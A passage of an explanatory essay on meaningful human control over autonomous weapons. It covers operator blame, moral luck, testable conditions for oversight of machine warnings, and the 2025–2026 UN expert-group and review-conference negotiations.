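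She may also be in danger. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also take care not to harm them, even at some risk to themselves. He discusses a memoir by Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, who was clearing cellars in a French village with grenades. Richards and another man shouted into one cellar twice and heard nothing. They were about to throw their grenades when a young woman called out. She and her family had been too frightened to answer. Shouting first could have got the soldiers killed if Germans had been below, but Walzer thinks they were right to do it. The story also shows that silence proves little, which is also true when an aircraft does not answer its radio.

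The operator's equivalent of shouting is a radio call. Suppose a real missile would hit a post with 20 soldiers, including her, and waiting for a reply makes it 5 percentage points more likely to get through and kill them all. Suppose 1 in 100 false warnings is about an airliner with 180 people on board, and a call would always identify it. The table shows the expected effect of waiting for a reply after each of 100 warnings.

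| Situation | Additional soldiers killed | Passengers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (19% of warnings right) | 19 | about 146 |
| Raid (92% of warnings right) | 92 | about 14 |

Walzer's critics give soldiers' lives more weight than he does. In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that, in fighting terrorism, a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around foreign civilians as they would around their own. In the port example, someone who valued one soldier as much as five passengers would still want the call on a quiet day, and someone who valued one passenger as much as five soldiers would still skip it in the raid. Walzer also says soldiers need not accept so much more risk that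 the operation would almost certainly fail or bring losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

### Luck

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly called a missile warning false in 1983, sometimes said that he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even. If another officer had made the same report on the same evidence, but the missiles had been real, many people who admire Petrov would condemn that officer. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous as moral luck in 1976. If people deserve blame only for what they control, both officers deserve the same judgement.

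Petrov's decision can be defended even if the warning was as likely to be true as false. He could not have stopped a real attack, so dismissing one would only have deprived Soviet leaders of a few minutes in which to take shelter or decide whether to retaliate. Reporting a false one might have led them to start a nuclear war. The unlucky officer could offer the same defence. A strict superior might answer that the duty officer's job was to pass on the warning and let others judge it. The port operator cannot use Petrov's defence, because her refusal may let a missile hit people she could have saved.

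Luck may still affect what a blameless person ought to feel. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people would think less of him if he did not. An operator who held fire for good reasons may feel the same about the dockworkers. Filler takes a related idea from Walzer, that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for a "moral remainder". Neither burden is a reason for others to condemn the operator. An inquiry could reduce the influence of luck by having reviewers judge her decision from the records before they learn what the object was.

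### How people assign blame

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whether that blame is deserved. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. The experiments varied how much of a military task the machine performed, and measured how much respondents blamed the drone operator for a hypothetical mistake that killed civilians. The more autonomous the machine was, the less respondents blamed the operator. They also had less personal trust in the operator, while their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

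This is some evidence that the public doesn't simply shift a machine's share of the blame onto the nearest human. It does not refute Elish, whose examples come from real accidents in which officials and journalists had already named a culprit. Even when blame falls, the blame that remains may still be unfair.

The remaining incident in the cheese-factory questionnaire suggests that both luck and reasons may matter. Douer and colleagues described a tired operator who obeyed a false alert about a container he had filled some hours earlier. The loss was 2,000 shekels, compared with 10,000 for the operator who ruined a recently filled container. The three managers held the tired operator only partly responsible, although they had blamed the other operator fully. The production worker blamed both fully. The managers may have been more lenient because the loss was smaller or because they thought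 the alert was more believable. The incidents differed in both respects, so we cannot tell from the answers whether luck or good reasons made the difference. A better test would describe one operator with the same evidence throughout, and vary only whether she accepts the warning and whether it is true.

Blame may also affect how soldiers behave. Some psychologists worry about moral buffering, in which a person follows a machine partly because sharing responsibility with it reduces guilt. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels change decisions to shoot. In 2024, 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 staged video clips as a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others.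 The cadets were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. The clips had correct AI-style labels, incorrect ones or none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often cadets decided correctly. In one set of clips, cadets wrongly shot a stranger holding a camera much more often than they failed to shoot one holding a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets preferred to trust their own eyes, partly because the instructions had said that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 cadets, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also measured shooting rather than guilt or blame, and the cadets had little guilt to escape because they were clicking a mouse at volunteer actors on film.

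## What meaningful human control requires when a machine gives the warning

The Australian cadets could see the stranger for themselves, and nobody punished them for ignoring a label. Weapon crews often have neither advantage. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for what a person needs before others can fairly hold her responsible for a weapon's use of force. Governments and campaigners have argued since 2013 about what it includes.

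The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. In 2013 the group asked Britain to accept that every individual attack must be under such control. It wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude people who press a button whenever a computer tells them to. Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; human judgement in time to intervene; and accountability to a certain standard. In *Evaluating human control*, the group calls the phrase a "placeholder" for the recognition that people must keep some capacity for control, so the phrase doesn't specify how much is enough.

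### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in a 2018 article. They started from a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if her way of deciding is her own and would have responded to good reasons for acting otherwise. They extended this idea to whole systems of machines, operators and rules.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The port battery fails this condition if it and its crew would still fire if the missile were an airliner, because their behaviour would not respond to the most important reason for holding fire. An unattended battery could pass this test if its software reliably distinguished airliners from missiles, while one with an attentive operator could fail if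 she only ever saw the word "hostile". On this account, putting a person at the console does not guarantee control and is not always necessary for it.

Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and know that others may rightly hold her answerable for its effects. Suppose the engineer knows the false-alarm rate but not that the army has put the battery near an airport, while the commander knows about the airport but not the rate. The condition is not met, because neither knows both facts. A general's "blank check", a promise to take the blame for whatever the battery does, does not meet it either, because he can make that promise without understanding the system.

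The theory does not settle whose reasons count. A commander may want every possible missile destroyed, while the passengers on a nearby airliner would want more caution. Software that spares nine airliners in ten tracks reasons better than software that spares five, but the theory also does not specify how many it must spare.

### Five conditions an army could test

For someone who receives a machine's warning, tracking and tracing suggest at least five practical conditions:

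- She has evidence that does not come from the machine's label. Testers can hide the label and see whether she still distinguishes threats from airliners better than chance, and whether she makes her mistakes on different objects from the machine.
- She has enough time to use that evidence. In a drill with a realistic workload, at least 19 checks in 20 should finish before the deadline.
- She knows roughly how often the machine is wrong. Asked how many of the next 100 warnings will be false, the port operator should answer about 80 on a quiet day and about 8 in a raid. An operator who answers "five", because someone told her the system was 95% accurate, does not know.
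- She has the power to refuse. Testers can have her refuse during a live drill and time how long the weapon takes to obey.
- She does not suffer for a reasonable refusal that turns out wrong. Reviewers can pick out such refusals without knowing what the object was, and then compare those operators' later ratings and postings with their colleagues'.

The last condition is easy to neglect because it concerns careers rather than equipment. The cheese-factory operators could expect blame whether they obeyed an alarm or questioned it. If an army punishes operators only for failing to stop an attack, they have a reason to fire that is unrelated to whether the object on the screen is a threat. Operators need protection when they reasonably disregard a warning that proves true and when they reasonably accept one that proves false.

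An army could also test directly whether a crew can tell false warnings from true ones. Suppose testers show a crew 200 warnings, of which 40 are false. If the crew refuses 36 of the false warnings and only 8 of the 160 true ones, its judgment is helping. But a crew that refuses 4 false warnings and 16 true ones has refused a tenth of each, which is no better than refusing warnings at random. Crews may be more careful when they know they are in a drill, so testers would learn more by inserting false warnings into ordinary shifts with the launcher disconnected.

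### Ten seconds and ten minutes

A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second, detected 25 kilometres from the port, arrives in 25 seconds. If the interceptor must launch 15 seconds before the missile arrives, an operator in veto mode has ten seconds to stop the launch. If a small boat approaches at 10 metres a second from 6 kilometres away, an operator in approval mode has about ten minutes.

| Condition | Ten-second veto | Ten-minute approval |
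|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Only what is already on the screen | Radio, camera, harbour records, another person |
| Time | 5 seconds left after noticing the warning, for a check that takes 35 | Enough for 17 such checks, one after another |
| Error rates | She must know them beforehand | She can look them up |
| Power to refuse | Only if the weapon obeys within seconds | She can withhold consent |
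| Protection for refusal | Hard to give, because she cannot gather reasons to show later | Easier, because she can record what she checked |

An operator's veto usually fails, but it can work if one button stops the shot and a single decisive fact, such as a civil transponder code, appears beside the threat label. Designers could also make the battery automatically hold fire and wait for a person's approval whenever a protective warning contradicts the threat warning, which is when a person is most likely to be needed.

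Even ten minutes to decide does not guarantee meaningful control. If 30 boats appear together, the operator has 20 seconds for each, about as long as reviewers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets in Gaza. And if the software's label is her only evidence, more time will not help her judge whether it is correct.

### Control before the warning

Many governments argue that people can exercise control earlier, by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. ISMLLW's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a set of training slides, divides control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings (such as no-fly zones) and human supervision. At a Geneva event in 2018, the researcher Anja Dahlmann described "boxed autonomy", an arrangement with almost no supervision. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, people would gather all the information and set all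 the safeguards in advance, and nobody would have an immediate understanding of the situation.

Limits can prevent many mistakes even if nobody notices a red symbol within five seconds. About 200 harmless aircraft pass the port each day, and the software mislabels 2% of them. If the battery stayed in veto mode all day with nobody watching, it would fire at about four of them. Suppose the commander instead allows veto mode only during a two-hour raid, and only in a sector that carries a quarter of the traffic. If flights are spread evenly through the day, about four harmless aircraft will enter the sector during the raid, and in about one raid in 12 the battery will fire at one of them. A maximum of four shots would limit the damage if the software failed completely.

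The objection to relying only on preset limits is that facts change after the commander sets them. Suppose that ten minutes later the harbour office calls to report that a rescue helicopter has taken off into the sector. Someone who takes the call and can switch the battery off can save the helicopter's crew, but nobody will answer if the commander has sent everyone to the shelter because the limits were supposed to be enough.

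Limits on target type can make such late warnings rarer. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are military only because of their current use. In a working paper for the UN experts (2026), it gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. An autonomous weapon that began its mission while the soldiers were aboard might strike after they had left. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which rarely become civilian during an attack.

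Longer missions also increase the need for someone who can intervene. An interceptor flies for seconds, so little can change on the way. If a munition circles over a town for two hours, a helicopter crew, bus passengers or people trying to surrender have much more time to come within its range. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers, points out that new technology can provide more frequent updates and so allow timelier intervention. This requires the munition to have a working communications link, which an enemy may jam. If no link can survive, tighter limits on area and duration are the only safeguards left after launch.

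### Missiles too fast to check

Defence against fast missiles is the best case for letting a weapon fire without a human check. If every shot had to wait for a completed radio call, the 1,000-metre-a-second missile would hit the port. The call would probably not have saved anyone, because no airliner flies nearly that fast, and most cruise at about 250 metres a second.

The commander could therefore let the battery fire automatically only at objects faster than 600 metres a second, which would rule out airliners, helicopters and almost all friendly jets in normal flight. The rule has to use measured speed and not the classifier's label, because the Patriot batteries of 2003 fired at friendly aircraft that their software had classified as missiles. Speed is also a more reliable limit than direction, which the misaligned launcher near Tehran measured wrongly in 2020. The commander would then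 exercise most of the control by setting the limit, and the crew's main task would be to switch the battery off if it behaved strangely.

Slower missiles are a harder problem. A cruise missile at 250 metres a second is as fast as an airliner, so no automatic speed limit can separate the two, and the speed rule leaves the decision to the operator. She has time to check one track but not two, so she cannot check them all if a dozen such missiles approach near an open airport. The state can help her by closing the airspace, as Iran failed to do, or by providing more crews and better sensors. But a surprise attack may come before anyone has closed the airspace, and then every available choice puts someone at serious risk.

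### What the UN experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on "elements" of a possible new instrument. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". Critics noticed the omission, and a side event in the programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, referred in its title to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

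Under the December draft, states should limit target types, area, duration and the number of engagements. They should provide understandable interfaces, train crews in the system's limitations, and prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. They must also ensure individual accountability and have ways to investigate incidents. Most of this would help the port operator. But the draft has no rule on how much time a supervisor needs, whether she must have her own evidence, or what may happen to her if she refuses. A self-destruct mechanism could also satisfy the draft's rule on deactivation, even if nobody could switch the weapon off in time.

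The group adopted its final elements by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026 because the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ran past midnight. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that US and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours. Austria complained openly that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

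The December draft had not contained the words "predictable" or "reliable" either. They were in a July 2026 draft, where the ICRC called them essential, so the experts lost an improvement made during the year. The restriction to military objects was in the December draft but had disappeared by July.

A week later, the group's chair and several states described the adopted elements in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table combines their descriptions with the Human Rights Watch account.

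| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Changes the system makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Absent, according to France |
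| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Automation bias | States should prevent and reduce it | Not among the losses named by France or Human Rights Watch |
| Interfaces and training | Understandable interfaces; training in the system's limitations | Not among the losses named by France or Human Rights Watch |
| Accountability | Individual accountability and investigation of incidents | Measures remain, but France wants more work on applying them |

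Nobody named automation bias, interfaces or training as a loss, but this is only weak evidence that the wording on them survived unchanged. The chair did mention a broad range of measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

Accounts of the legal scope differ slightly. Human Rights Watch says it narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway had understood to include human rights law where it applies in war.

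The elements also define the weapons they cover as any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect while its operators do nothing. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this definition in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Before the adoption, the chair said in another United Nations transcript that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. The port battery therefore seems to be covered even in approval mode, because it can also fire without consent. Software that only proposes targets for an officer's approval seems to fall outside the definition, although officers can follow its advice just as uncritically. Sari warns that the loose wording could also cover parts of a sensor network merely because they might feed data to an autonomous weapon.

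### What states mean by "control"

In the group's last week, delegates argued about what a commander must be able to do after switching a weapon on. The chair had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the expected effects that the attack will comply with IHL. Ireland wanted them also to be able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Under the chair's version, the commander who set his limits at seven o'clock might already have done his duty when the harbour office called, whereas Ireland's would require him to have a way to stop the battery at ten past seven.

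The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records several readings:

- Singapore objected that Ireland's wording seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.
- Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through design, settings, planning and activation, and opposed even the chair's version because it might require a human determination for each use.
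- Britain wanted to keep judgement human but treated control as a wider set of measures, some of them built into the machine or the way armed forces govern it.
- The ICRC argued that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily the weapon directly, and that the listed measures are all compulsory.
- Norway replied to Singapore that nobody was asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a new judgement during an attack, people must be able to carry it out.
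- Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, since a commander can be diligent while his weapon gives him no means of restraining it.

Norway's reading deals best with late warnings. It would not forbid automatic fire at the fastest missiles, because nobody can form a new judgement about them in the seconds available. It would require a working off switch when a weapon runs for two hours and a telephone call during that time can change what the commander knows. Its weakness is that a state could avoid the duty by arranging never to receive such calls, unless the duty of constant care also obliges it to keep monitoring for new information.

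The disagreement remained despite the consensus. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes, which would let a government count a five-second veto as control.

### National policies

The main US rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023. Weapon systems must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the situation and need not involve manual control. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each shot.

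The directive sets several specific duties. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and similar objects are exempt from this approval, but not from the rest of the directive.

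Of the five conditions, the directive covers the power to refuse reasonably well and knowledge of the system's limits in part. It sets no minimum time for a check, does not require independent evidence and offers no protection for a reasonable refusal. It is also an internal policy, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite without foreign approval.

China has described a narrower class of weapons as unacceptable. In a 2022 paper for the UN experts, it listed five characteristics of these weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, any working veto would exclude it, even if a supervisor had too little time to use the veto.

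### The review conference of November 2026

Parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, about 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

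The parties compromised early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It still wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position and would also prohibit any system that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

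Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States had praised the elements but wanted more work on how existing law applies, through further meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Switzerland still wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. This combination might suit machine warnings. A treaty could require a working means of stopping a weapon, and a separate guide, which would be easier to update, could set out how to test crews and interfaces.

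Support for binding rules has grown. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts record slightly different commitments, and under a consensus rule even 127 supporters would not be enough.

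Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Other states did this in 1997, banning anti-personnel landmines after the convention had produced only weaker limits. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty, and several European states have since left it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could bind willing states sooner, but it might not bind the armed forces that use such weapons most. In September, South Africa, which wants a mandate for negotiations, joined Russia and India in warning against moving the subject out of the convention.
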